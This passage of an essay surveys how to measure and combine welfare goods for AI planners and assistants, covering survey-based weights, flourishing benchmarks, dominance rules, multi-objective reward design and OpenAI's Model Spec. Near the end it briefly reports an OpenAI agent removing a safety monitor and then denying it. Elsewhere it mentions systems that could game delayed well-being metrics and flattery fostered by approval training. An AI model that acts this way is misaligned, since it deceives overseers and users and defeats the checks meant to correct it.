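About 89 percent of participants felt well represented, and the same share thought the final graph was fair even if their own value hadn't come out as the wisest. The graph's arrows formed only one small loop in which each value was wiser than the last.

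These results show that people accepted the procedure, but are weaker evidence that their values converge. The 85 values make 3,570 pairs, and 100 arrows cover fewer than 3 percent of them, so loops had little chance to appear. GPT-4 also wrote every story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model can bias the method. A stricter test would give some participants stories in which the same person moves in the opposite direction. If most of them also said that this person had become wiser, the arrows would reflect how persuasively GPT-4 tells stories.

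## Measuring welfare by several goods and combining them in one score

Instead of working out what people would want after deliberation, a planner can score each life on several goods, such as pleasure, friendship and knowledge, and add up the results:

W = Σᵢ Σₖ wₖgᵢₖ

Here gᵢₖ is the amount of good k that being i has, and wₖ is the weight of one unit of that good. The planner has to choose the goods, find a way to measure each one, and set the weights, which work as exchange rates between the goods.

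Suppose a man scores 80 out of 100 for pleasure, 10 for friendship and 20 for knowledge, while his sister scores 60, 70 and 50. He is better off if only pleasure counts. If every good has a weight of 1, his sister is better off, by 180 to 110. If a unit of pleasure counts for more than 4.5 units of friendship or knowledge, he is better off.

### Why count more than pleasure

The best-known argument for adding other goods is Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. You float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, which give you any experiences you choose, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. While you are inside, you think it is all real. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in for life. The experiences would be as rich as anyone could want, so the refusal suggests that people care about something besides how their lives feel.

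But people may refuse only because they are attached to the lives they have. Felipe De Brigard (2010) tested this by asking students to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along and could now leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, they split roughly evenly between staying and leaving. Dan Weijers (2014) asked people to choose for a stranger who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and they were also split fairly evenly.

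Van der Deijl (2018), in *Is pleasure all that is good about experience?*, cites both studies and concludes that the objection is much weaker than philosophers long thought. He adds that a person may refuse for moral reasons unrelated to their own welfare. For example, a father might stay out because his children need him. Still, attachment to the familiar should have kept nearly all of De Brigard's students in the machine, but about half preferred an unknown reality to the only life they had known. Contact with reality therefore does seem to matter to many people, though that doesn't prove it is good for them.

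Van der Deijl's own argument works even for someone who would plug in. He holds that only experience can make a life better or worse, but that pleasure isn't the only thing that makes an experience good. Someone who watches Ingmar Bergman's *Scenes from a Marriage*, in which a husband leaves his wife for a younger woman, gives up the pleasure of a cheerful film for something beautiful and moving. A hedonist could call any valuable experience a pleasure, but then couldn't say that the viewer had given up any pleasure. Van der Deijl also mentions people with Alzheimer's disease who seem stuck in a joyful mood, and who may feel more pleasure than most people but have lost the ability to connect their experiences and make sense of them.

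Van der Deijl treats novelty as another separate good. Bramble thinks repeated pleasures add nothing to a life. He compares pleasure to colourfulness, since a small painting with many bright colours is more colourful than a huge one in two drab shades. Van der Deijl replies that a meal of many small dishes that are merely fine may be better than a plate of your favourite food, but it isn't more pleasurable.

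On the theory he sketches, the balance of pleasure over pain settles how well a life goes up to a certain level. Above it, goods such as novelty, compassion, self-understanding and beauty matter more and more, provided the person gets at least some pleasure from them. He leaves the details open, but a simple version is:

W = P, if P is at most L
W = L + E × (1 − L/P), if P is above L

P is the net pleasure in a life, L is the level, and E is the amount of the other goods. In the earlier example, Haydn's life contained 77,000 units of pleasure and the oyster's one unit a year. If L is 20,000 and the other goods in Haydn's life come to 30,000, his life is worth about 42,000. The oyster has none of those goods, so its life is never worth more than 20,000, however long it lasts.

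This limits how much pleasure alone can add to welfare. The drawback is that someone who has never had any good except pleasure, and has already passed the level, would gain nothing from another happy year.

### Goods that leave a person cold

The main objection to lists of goods also rests on Railton's claim that a person's good must connect with something she would find attractive. Suppose the planner introduces the man with few friends to a lively social circle. His friendship score rises from 10 to 60, but he finds the company tedious and his pleasure falls from 80 to 60. With equal weights, his total rises by 30, so the planner counts this as a benefit. Philosophers call this problem alienation, because what the theory counts as good for him is unconnected to anything he cares about. Antti Kauppinen makes the same point about novelty, which doesn't clearly benefit someone who doesn't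 enjoy it at all.

Van der Deijl avoids this by counting the other goods only when they come with some pleasure. That protects the man if he gets no pleasure from his new friends. But if one of them makes him laugh once, the full 50 units might count. The planner could make the value of friendship proportional to the man's enjoyment of it, as in Feldman's adjusted hedonism, but then friendship only changes the weight of pleasures he already has.

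A defender of lists can also deny that people must always respond to what is good for them. Someone with severe depression may feel nothing for her friends or her work. It seems more natural to say that the illness stops her from enjoying good things than that they have stopped being good for her. Railton could agree, since he asks what she would find attractive if she were rational and aware. This reply works less well for the man who prefers his own company, because nothing seems to be wrong with him.

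A planner could instead let people set the weights themselves. A good that leaves nearly everyone cold would then count for almost nothing.

### Asking people for exchange rates

Economists have long used prices to add up different goods. If bread costs $2 and a cinema ticket $10, a shopper who buys some of each presumably values one more ticket about as much as five more loaves, or she would spend her money differently. A statistician can therefore weight loaves and tickets by their prices, and small rises in the total will track small rises in the shopper's utility. Health and friendship have no prices, so Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, proposed using surveys to find weights that would take the place of prices.

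"Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction" (Benjamin et al., 2014) lists 136 aspects of well-being drawn from philosophy, psychology and economics. It reports a survey that asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between pairs of hypothetical options that differed in a few of these aspects. Benjamin and his colleagues knew that such answers can be biased, but thought it better to use them than to "paternalistically rely" on experts. Happiness, life satisfaction and health had large weights, but so did family, security, moral values and freedom of choice. When the same people voted between national policies, political rights and compassion towards the poor also had large weights. A planner who uses such weights therefore has to decide whether to ask people what they would choose for themselves or which policies they would vote for.

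Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *What Do People Want?*, used a more precise design with 126 aspects. Respondents first rated each aspect of their own lives from 0 to 100. They then chose between small changes from those starting points, such as four more points for their family's happiness or five more for having their traditions honoured. The computer picked the size of each change at random, from one to eight points. The statistical model is:

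P(j) = Φ[(ln Mⱼ − ln Mₖ + ln(Δⱼ/Δₖ)) / σ]

P(j) is the probability of choosing the improvement in aspect j over the one in aspect k. Mⱼ and Mₖ are the weights of one point of each aspect, Δⱼ and Δₖ are the sizes of the changes, and σ is larger for people who choose less consistently. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the value in the bracket into a probability, which is one half when that value is zero. For example, if people are equally likely to choose two points of health or eight points of excitement, a point of health has four times the weight of a point of excitement.

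The main estimates come from 574,282 choices by 896 people. Benjamin and colleagues scaled the weights so that the average aspect has a weight of 1, and used software to group aspects with similar descriptions. Some of the groups were:

| Group of aspects | Average weight |
|---|---|
| Family health and well-being | 4.17 |
| Love and relationships | 3.60 |
| Financial security | 2.70 |
| Sleep | 1.04 |
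| Social justice | 0.24 |
| Social trust | 0.21 |

Among single aspects, parents gave their children's health a weight of about 67. Life satisfaction, which many researchers use as a summary of well-being, had a weight of only about 2.

These weights are a ranking of kinds. If a point is the same amount of everything, one point of a child's health is worth 67 points of the average good. The respondents made the ranking, and unlike Mill's judges, they didn't have to enjoy the higher good to qualify. But a point may not be the same amount of everything. Benjamin and colleagues compare this to asking whether people value grapes or watermelons more, which depends on whether you count pieces or pounds. When they recalculated the weights using standard deviations instead of points, the order of the aspects hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.992).

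A simpler method would be to ask people how important each aspect is. Their ratings put the aspects in an order similar to that of the weights, and correlate at 0.84 with the logarithms of the weights. But each equal step up in the ratings corresponds to multiplying the weight by roughly the same factor, so a planner who used the ratings as weights would greatly understate the differences between goods.

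Respondents may also have given the answers they thought they should give. Benjamin and colleagues asked whether someone might play down how much they wanted each aspect because openly wanting it would look bad. People said this most about having a higher income than those around them, and least about their children's health. These answers accounted for about 15 percent of the variation between weights, and correcting for them left the order of the weights much the same. The sample is a bigger limitation, because the respondents were Americans who did paid online tasks, and they were younger and better educated than the country as a whole. Their weights also differed a lot, mostly within groups of the same age, sex or income. Maximising welfare with average weights could therefore still mean promoting friendships for someone who doesn't want them.

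These weights describe small changes, which is a problem for an optimiser. People often give more weight to what they lack, so the ranking partly reflects what is scarce. Older respondents gave physical health more weight, probably because they had less of it. A planner who kept the same weights while making large changes would keep pursuing a good well past the point where people had enough of it. Benjamin and his colleagues said in their earlier paper that the index can track small changes but gives only a partial ranking when changes are large.

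Adding these scores across people also counts some welfare more than once. A child's health appears in the child's own score and, with a very large weight, in the scores of both parents. An orphan's health appears only once, so the planner would have less reason to treat an orphan than a child with parents.

Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2021), in *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, asked people what they had in mind when they answered standard questions about happiness and life satisfaction. Their answers differed from researchers' assumptions about whose lives and which period the questions covered.

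Some people may have no exact exchange rate between goods. Suppose Ana scores 40 for health and 70 for friendship, and Ben scores 60 and 30. If a point of friendship is worth half a point of health, they are equally well off. If people can say only that it is worth between 0.3 and 1 points of health, their answers don't determine which of the two needs help more. Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, show that any method that produces a complete ranking in such cases requires a value judgement beyond the preferences people report.

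### Scores for AI systems

AI developers who want to go beyond approval have begun to use this research. Anderson and colleagues propose an optional well-being mode that would judge a chatbot by delayed outcomes such as regret and progress towards goals. They describe three kinds of training signal, which differ in cost. Their example is a user who keeps asking what someone's ambiguous romantic signals mean. "They're probably just busy" is comforting each time, but over several weeks it can stop the user from facing the truth.

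The signal that takes the least work to produce is a score for single replies, based on features that psychologists link to well-being, such as encouraging the user to consider the other person's perspective. Another takes more work because it requires training a second model to predict the outcome of an unfinished conversation. If the model's prediction for the user's eventual clarity goes from 40 to 45, then 43, then 60, the three replies receive 5, −2 and 17 points. These add up to 20, the total rise in the prediction, so the chatbot gets feedback on every reply without an incentive to prolong the conversation. The signal that takes the most work comes from asking users weeks later whether they regret what they did, then comparing whole conversations.

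Anderson and colleagues would keep helpfulness, support, truthfulness and the user's agency as separate targets. Their relative weights would change with the situation and with the role the user picks: a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks along, or a coach that challenges. This gives the user some control over the weights. Critics may call the approach paternalistic or worry about the private information it needs. In response, Anderson and colleagues propose that people opt in, get a reason whenever the chatbot disagrees with them, and can overrule it. They accept that default settings and labels could still steer people.

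Delayed outcomes are harder to fake than a thumbs-up, but a capable system could still find ways to score well on them without helping the user. A user who never learns that a better option existed won't regret missing it, and one whose chatbot talks her into easier goals will make faster progress. Anderson and colleagues want developers to test such measures before training on them.

In *Positive Alignment*, researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities propose a broader technical aim that adds human flourishing to safety, including health, meaning, character and close relationships. They compare current safety work to psychology for most of the twentieth century, which learned a great deal about mental illness but little about what makes a life good. A chatbot that avoids every known harm may still do nothing to help people flourish. But they warn against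 treating well-being as one quantity to maximise, and want people and communities to decide which goals a system pursues for them. This leaves developers with little guidance on how to combine the goods.

Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, tested language models with 1,229 questions on character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. More than three quarters of the questions had a correct answer, and many of these came from existing tests on subjects such as anatomy. For the rest, other language models, acting as experts, marked each answer against 25 yes-or-no questions with different weights. A harmful answer lost 100 points, but any negative total became zero, so it could score the same as a useless one.

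The overall score is a geometric mean, which multiplies the seven scores and takes the seventh root:

G = (x₁ × x₂ × … × x₇)^(1/7)

A model that scores 80 on six dimensions and 20 on the seventh gets an overall score of about 66, whereas an ordinary average would give it 71. One more point on the weak dimension raises the overall score about four times as much as one more point on a strong one. Giving all seven dimensions the same role in the formula is a decision to make faith as important as health, even though it looks neutral.

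The choice of dimensions also affects the overall score. The list comes mainly from Tyler VanderWeele of Harvard, who looked for goods that nearly everyone wants and that people seek for their own sake. He regarded religious community as a path to flourishing rather than one of its main parts. Gloo, a technology company that works with churches, directed the research, and the team added faith as a dimension. OpenAI's o3, the best model in the first results, scored 72 overall but 43 on faith. Without that dimension it would have scored 78.

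A later version keeps the seven dimensions but judges answers from a Christian point of view. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026) explains that many of the dimensions contain moral assumptions that vary between value systems. Two panels can therefore agree on the goods but disagree a great deal about what counts as having them. Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026) says that all the models did substantially worse on the Christian version. Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative* reports that none of 36 models scored above 78 in June 2026.

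*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) covers longer conversations. A judge passes or fails the system on each item, depending on whether it showed a specified good behaviour or avoided a specified bad one. According to ImpactBench's website, the developers plan to publish profiles similar to nutrition labels so that parents and teachers can see how a system does in each area. Both benchmarks grade what a system says, which is much easier to collect than evidence that people's lives improved.

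### Whether a richer score stops cheap satisfaction

In the budget example, ten humans yielded 500 units of pleasure and a thousand simple beings yielded 1,000. If friendship, knowledge and achievement add 100 units to each human life and nothing to the life of a simple being, the humans score 1,500 and the planner chooses them.

Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could have these goods too, and in much larger amounts. A digital mind could know more than any human and pursue ever more elaborate projects without losing motivation. It could begin life with perfect moral motivation and never do anything wrong. Friendship might consist of loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared history, which designers could provide very efficiently. If a digital mind scored 150, like a human, but needed only 10 units of resource, the budget would support a hundred of them, for a total score of 15,000.

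The experience machine doesn't rule out this outcome, because two digital minds that know and care about each other would be real friends. The outcome does seem better than a world of yayflies, since it contains scholarship and love, but the humans are still gone.

Weights taken from human surveys wouldn't protect them either. An engineer could supply the most heavily weighted good by giving each digital mind simulated children who never fall ill. Theories on which a being flourishes by fulfilling its purpose may be even easier to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom note that a digital mind's purpose might come from its creator's intentions, and a creator could intend it to do something trivial.

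A geometric mean seems more promising, because a being with no friendship or knowledge scores zero, and so does any number of such beings. Suppose each human has 50 units of pleasure, 50 of friendship and 50 of knowledge. The geometric mean is 50, so ten humans score 500 in total. But a hermit with no friends would also score zero, however wise and contented. An engineer could also give each simple being one unit of friendship and one of knowledge, perhaps by having pairs of programs exchange greetings and remember them. If each being then needed 1.5 units of resources, the available resources would support 666 of them, each with a score of 1, and their total of 666 would exceed the humans' 500.

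Pain causes a further problem because it can make scores negative, and two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. A being with −10 for pleasure, −10 for friendship and 10 for knowledge would score 10. If the planner prevented this by turning negative scores into zeros, as Hilliard and colleagues do with harmful answers, a life of agony would count the same as a life without pleasure, and halving the agony would not raise the score.

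Van der Deijl's theory handles pain better, because below his level only the balance of pleasure over pain counts. But simple beings stay below that level, so their pleasure counts in full. With a level of 20 and other goods worth 100, each human in the budget example scores 80. Ten humans score 800, and the planner again chooses the thousand simple beings.

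## Pursuing several goods without one score

A designer who can't find acceptable weights for pleasure, friendship and knowledge could score them separately and never add up the scores. Sen (1981), in *Plural Utility*, explored the idea that a person's utility is a list of distinct things, not a single quantity. Some lists can be compared without weights. If one option is at least as good as another on every count and better on at least one, it is better overall, and economists say it dominates the other. If each option is better on some count, this rule doesn't rank them, so it produces only a partial ordering.

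Suppose a man is retiring and an AI assistant has drawn up three plans for him, each with a score out of 10 for every good.

| Plan | Pleasure | Understanding | Friendship |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 5 |

B is better than C, because it offers more pleasure, more understanding and as much friendship. A offers more pleasure than B but less of the other goods, so A and B are unranked. A and C are also unranked, because A offers more pleasure than C but less friendship.

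To choose between A and B by adding, the designer needs weights. If pleasure has a share w of the total weight and the other two goods split the rest equally, the scores are:

A = 9w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 7w

B = 5w + 5.5(1 − w) = 5.5 − 0.5w

A beats B only if w, the weight on pleasure, is above 3.5/7.5, or about 47 percent. Someone who gives pleasure half the weight therefore prefers A, while someone who gives it a third prefers B. Nobody can prefer C to B unless they give some good a negative weight.

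People who disagree about exact weights may still agree on a range. Sen once asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome could have outweighed the other Romans' losses. The answer is no under all remotely sensible weights, so nobody needs to fix precise ones. B ranks above A if everyone agrees that pleasure deserves between 20 and 40 percent of the weight, but the two remain unranked if the range is 30 to 60 percent. A designer could take the range from surveys like those Benjamin and colleagues ran, though their respondents' weights differed so much that many options would stay unranked.

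### How little dominance settles

Dominance decides fewer cases as the list of goods gets longer. If two options have random and unrelated scores on k goods, the chance that one dominates the other is 2/2ᵏ, which is 25 percent for three goods, 1.6 percent for seven and 0.2 percent for ten. Real goods often go together. For example, healthy people tend to be happier. Dominance should therefore be more common than these figures suggest, but a designer with a hundred goods can still expect it to settle very few choices.

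The designer also has to decide which goods to list. If novelty becomes a fourth good, and C scores 4 for it while B scores 3, then B no longer beats C. Leaving novelty out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, so the rule still excludes some goods, even though it gives no listed good more weight than another.

In the budget example, a planner could score human satisfaction and the satisfaction of simple beings separately. Ten humans then score (500, 0), a thousand simple beings score (0, 1,000), and five humans with 500 simple beings score (250, 500). None of these plans dominates another. The rule excludes only waste, such as supporting nine humans and 50 simple beings when the budget would cover nine humans and 100, so the planner can't use it to decide whether to replace the humans with simple beings.

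Dominance does have one advantage over the square-root formula, under which splitting the simple beings into two species reduced the humans' share of the budget. Under dominance, splitting a kind in two can remove a ranking but never reverse one, so a planner who divides kinds too finely only gets less guidance.

### Choosing when neither option is better

Two plans can be unranked without being equally good. Suppose the assistant raises plan A's pleasure score slightly, to 9.5. The new plan, A+, is better than A. If A and B had been equally good, A+ would also be better than B. But A+ and B remain unranked, because B still offers more understanding and friendship.

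For a single choice, the assistant can pick any option that no other option dominates, which rules out C but allows either A or B. A hungry donkey between two bales of different hay should eat one of them even if it can't rank them.

A series of choices is more dangerous. Suppose the man is on plan B and the assistant offers to switch him to A. A and B are unranked, so switching seems permissible. The assistant then offers to switch him from A to C, which are also unranked. After two permissible switches he is on C, which is worse than B, and if each switch cost $100, he has paid $200 to get there.

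The assistant could avoid this by remembering what it has given up and refusing anything that a past option dominates. It would then never accept C after leaving B. It could also switch only when the new option is better, in which case the man stays on B. That rule is safe but makes the outcome depend on the starting point. A planner would keep whichever population they started with, whether ten humans or a thousand simple beings. Or the assistant could describe both plans and let the man choose, which seems best when there is someone to ask.

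Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that rational agents need not follow expected utility theory, which requires a complete ranking. They suggest building tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent within a particular task but don't fit any overall utility function. With the memory rule, a system can lack a complete ranking and still avoid being led through a series of choices back to where it started, although two systems with different histories may treat the same offer differently.

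### Algorithms for separate objectives

Most AI research still assumes a single scale of value. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most of them relied on preferences instead of defining values, and the work often amounted to maximising utility.

In reinforcement learning, a system usually receives one number after each action, called a reward, and learns to make the sum of its rewards as large as possible. A designer can replace the number with a list, such as one entry each for pleasure, understanding and friendship. The system then looks for policies, which are rules for what to do in every situation, that no other policy dominates. One way to find them is to work backwards:

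1. At the last decision, list the scores each action would lead to and delete any that another action dominates.
2. At the decision before, add each action's immediate scores to every list that survived, then delete the dominated ones again.
3. Continue back to the start and show a person the policies that remain.

The person picks one of the unranked options, so the designer never has to set weights for the different goods. But there can be too many options for anyone to read. With three unranked actions at each of ten decisions, there are up to 59,049 sequences to compare.

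Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list other ways to represent incomplete preferences. A system could give each option a range of values and rank two options only when their ranges don't overlap. If a concert is worth 6 to 9 to Ana, a museum 5 to 7, and staying in 0 to 2, the system ranks both outings above staying in but doesn't rank them against each other. A conditional preference network records preferences that hold when everything else is fixed, such as wanting white wine if dinner is fish and red if it is beef. These preferences may not determine how Ana would rank fish with red wine against beef with white.

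Another approach is to set a minimum for every good. Nussbaum takes roughly this approach. She argues that a government should bring everyone up to a threshold in each of the central goods they have a right to expect, and that more political freedom doesn't make up for too little food. If the man's plan must have at least 4 points of everything, A fails and B beats C. But the minimums determine much of what weights would otherwise determine. If the designer required 8 points of pleasure and only 1 of each other good, A would be the only plan left.

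Minimums also don't settle the choice when no plan meets them all. Suppose the only plans score (9, 3, 5) and (5, 6, 2). With a minimum of 4, the first is one point short on understanding and the second is two points short on friendship. The designer has to decide how much each shortfall matters, which again means weighting the goods. A planner that applied the minimums to every being it created would make no yayflies, but it could fill the world with beings who had exactly 4 points of each good, as it could under a critical level.

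A designer can also rank the objectives in order of priority. The algorithm finds the best achievable score on the top objective, discards every option that falls short of it by more than a set tolerance, and repeats this for the next objective with the remaining options. With no tolerance, higher objectives have absolute priority, and under uncertainty the lower ones hardly ever affect the choice. Allowing some tolerance gives the lower objectives more influence.

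| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Pick anything undominated | A or B |
| At least 4 points of every good, then dominance | B |
| At least 8 points of pleasure and 1 of the others | A |
| Pleasure, then understanding, no tolerance | A |
| Pleasure, then understanding, tolerance of 4 points | B |
| Friendship, then pleasure, no tolerance | B |

The tolerance works as a crude exchange rate, since it lets the algorithm give up as much as 4 points of pleasure for any gain in understanding, however small. It can also make the choice depend on options that the algorithm rejects. Suppose someone adds plan D, which scores 10 for pleasure and nothing for the other goods. The best pleasure score is now 10, so with a tolerance of 4 only A and D remain. A offers more understanding than D, so the algorithm now chooses A instead of B.

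### What a single reward can't express

A single number can't represent an incomplete ranking, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Giving A and B the same number doesn't help, because A+, which is better than A, would then have to rank above B.

Weights can also fail to pick the option a designer wants. Suppose three plans for a weekend score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for pleasure and friendship. None dominates another, and a designer might well prefer the balanced one. But no choice of weights will select it, because if pleasure has a weight of w and friendship 1 − w, the balanced plan always scores 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5.

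Multiplying each plan's scores would select the third plan, since the products are 0, 0 and 16. However, reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, and the sum of the products can differ from the product of the totals. Someone who spends one weekend on each extreme plan gets 10 units of pleasure and 10 of friendship in total. Multiplying these totals gives 100, although the reward for each weekend would have been zero.

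Preferences about how things unfold cause a different problem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that a Markovian reward, which depends only on the current situation and action, can't express them. Suppose a woman wants to spend part of her day off with friends and part listening to music, in either order, and would find a whole day of either one worse. Suppose also that the reward depends only on the activity and whether it is morning or afternoon.

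- If she listens to music in the morning, the afternoon reward for seeing friends must be higher than the afternoon reward for music.
- If she sees friends in the morning, the afternoon reward for music must be higher than the afternoon reward for seeing friends.

No pair of afternoon rewards can meet both conditions, so the system needs a record of what she did in the morning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention one remedy, a reward machine, which is a small program that tracks relevant past events and changes the rewards accordingly. A system that applied Bramble's view that repeated pleasures add little to a life would also need such a record, because a repeat may feel exactly as good as the original.

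Despite these results, a single reward can usually reproduce a pattern of choices once a designer has settled on it. Given enough memory, the reward can be 1 for the chosen policy and 0 for every other. Absolute priority over uncertain outcomes is an exception, since no finite score reproduces it. If the designer is still undecided, a single reward doesn't record that, and training on it gives the system no incentive to pause and check.

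### Standards for particular jobs

A designer can also reduce how often a system has to compare goods by giving it a limited job. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with standards that suit its social role and that everyone with a stake in the system has negotiated and agreed on. A narrow system would follow criteria for its task, and a general assistant would follow an ideal of a good assistant.

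An AI mathematics tutor, for example, might have to improve a pupil's understanding, admit its mistakes and stop at bedtime. It doesn't need to score algebra against time with friends, because the pupil and her parents decide how many evenings she spends on algebra. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think learning a reward from people's choices suits narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values. A route planner that weighs minutes against road tolls seems a good example.

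They also object that developers confuse judgements about a particular norm with overall preferences. A rater who marks one answer as more polite hasn't said that she would rather receive it. Keeping these judgements apart would give a developer separate evidence on politeness, accuracy and helpfulness, like the separate scores for the retirement plans.

The proposal is attractive for ordinary products, but somebody still has to divide resources between the roles. A council with money for either a tutor or a companion for lonely people has to compare understanding with friendship, even if neither system has to. Negotiation may also reproduce the bargaining problem Shulman and Bostrom raised, in which the outcome favours whoever has the most power. Simple beings can't negotiate, so their place in the standards would depend on people who cared about them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present their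 paper as a research agenda, not a decisive argument for any one proposal.

### OpenAI's five values

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, is a working example of a standard for a role, though OpenAI writes it and no wider group negotiates it. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, announced a version built around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises what they mean:

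- Faithfulness to human intent means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it.
- Harm minimisation means respecting firm safety limits and taking account of foreseeable consequences.
- Honesty and transparency mean telling the truth about what the model knows, what it does and where it is unsure.
- Human agency means making people better able to see their situation clearly, decide for themselves and act on their decisions.
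- Care means considering how everyone affected is placed, keeping to social and professional norms, and doing reliable work.

OpenAI calls faithfulness the foundation. The list doesn't include pleasure or satisfaction, and maximising welfare isn't the model's job. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explained that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

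The values often pull in different directions, as the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out. A user may want help with something that could hurt a third party, or may want reassurance when the honest answer is discouraging. OpenAI handles conflicts between instructions mainly through a chain of command, which ranks instructions by who gave them. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the new version leaves this chain fundamentally unchanged. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version from the previous October, sets out the levels, from highest to lowest:

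1. Root rules, which come only from the Spec and which nobody can override.
2. System rules, which OpenAI can vary between products or groups of users.
3. Instructions from developers who build products on the model.
4. Instructions from users.
5. Guidelines, which context alone can override. A user who asks the model to talk like a pirate, for example, implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

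A higher-level instruction overrides a lower-level one, and a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level. Suppose the developer of a homework app tells the model not to write pupils' essays, and a pupil asks it to write one. The model follows the developer's instruction and doesn't have to weigh the pupil's relief against the understanding she would miss. When two root-level principles conflict, the 2025 version makes inaction the default.

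The 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec adds guidance on handling incomplete instructions. Preferences the model infers from context never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). For example, an agent that pays someone's bills automatically should check with them first if a supplier's bank details have changed. The model can argue for one side if a user asks, but it shouldn't assume the user wants this just because it would please them. This rule addresses the flattery that training on approval encouraged.

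OpenAI also warns, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that they could regret it and help them think it over, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of their later view as a decision they have already made. This gives deliberated preferences a smaller role than coherent extrapolated volition would, because the AI predicts people's wishes but leaves them to act on the predictions.

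The chain of command ranks principles, though not kinds of satisfaction, because a principle's level determines who can set it aside. In the 2026 version, OpenAI moved its principle on controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, so users can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regretted the change, but reported that, according to an AI model he had consulted, it made no practical difference.

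Ranking instructions also leaves a lot to the model's judgement when only one person has given an instruction and carrying it out brings two values into conflict. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the balance it struck. The company admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec. A week before publishing the new version, it reported that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

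### Whether acting amounts to ranking

A system that has to act must eventually rank plans A and B. If it puts the retired man on plan A, he gets the pleasure and misses the friendships he would have had under B, just as he would if the designer had given pleasure more than 47 percent of the weight. So the system may seem to rank the goods whatever its designer intended, and separate scores may seem only to hide the weights.

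A single choice doesn't show that the assistant is using hidden weights. Suppose it picks A over B on Monday, and on Tuesday picks B over A+, which is A with slightly more pleasure. If the other goods are weighted equally, Monday's choice requires pleasure to have more than 47 percent of the weight, and Tuesday's requires less than 44 percent. Other positive weights can't fit both choices either, because A+ is better than A on any of them. It would therefore be wrong to claim that the assistant secretly ranked the goods. Each choice is still defensible on its own, since the man never ends up with a plan that another available plan dominates.

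The objection is stronger for a system that makes the same kind of choice many times. If an assistant used by a million retired people puts 700,000 of them on plans like A and 300,000 on plans like B, many will have more pleasure and fewer friends than they might have had, whether the split came from weights, a coin toss or the order in which the software lists the plans. Tie-breaking rules can have large effects, as one did on political hostility in the Twitter experiment by Milli and colleagues.

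Doing nothing does not avoid the problem either. An automated ambulance dispatcher that sends no one because it has not ranked two patients' claims leaves both without help. Inaction is often a sensible default for a chatbot, since someone else can usually act instead, but it becomes a poor default as more decisions depend on the system.

A designer can therefore leave out a general ranking of goods, but the system's choices will still favour some goods over others. Separate scores make it possible to show people the options before the system chooses, and to let each person choose differently. The retired man, for example, can look at plans A and B and say which he wants. In the budget example, the planner has to choose before any of the beings exist, so the outcome depends on a tie-breaking rule that somebody else wrote.
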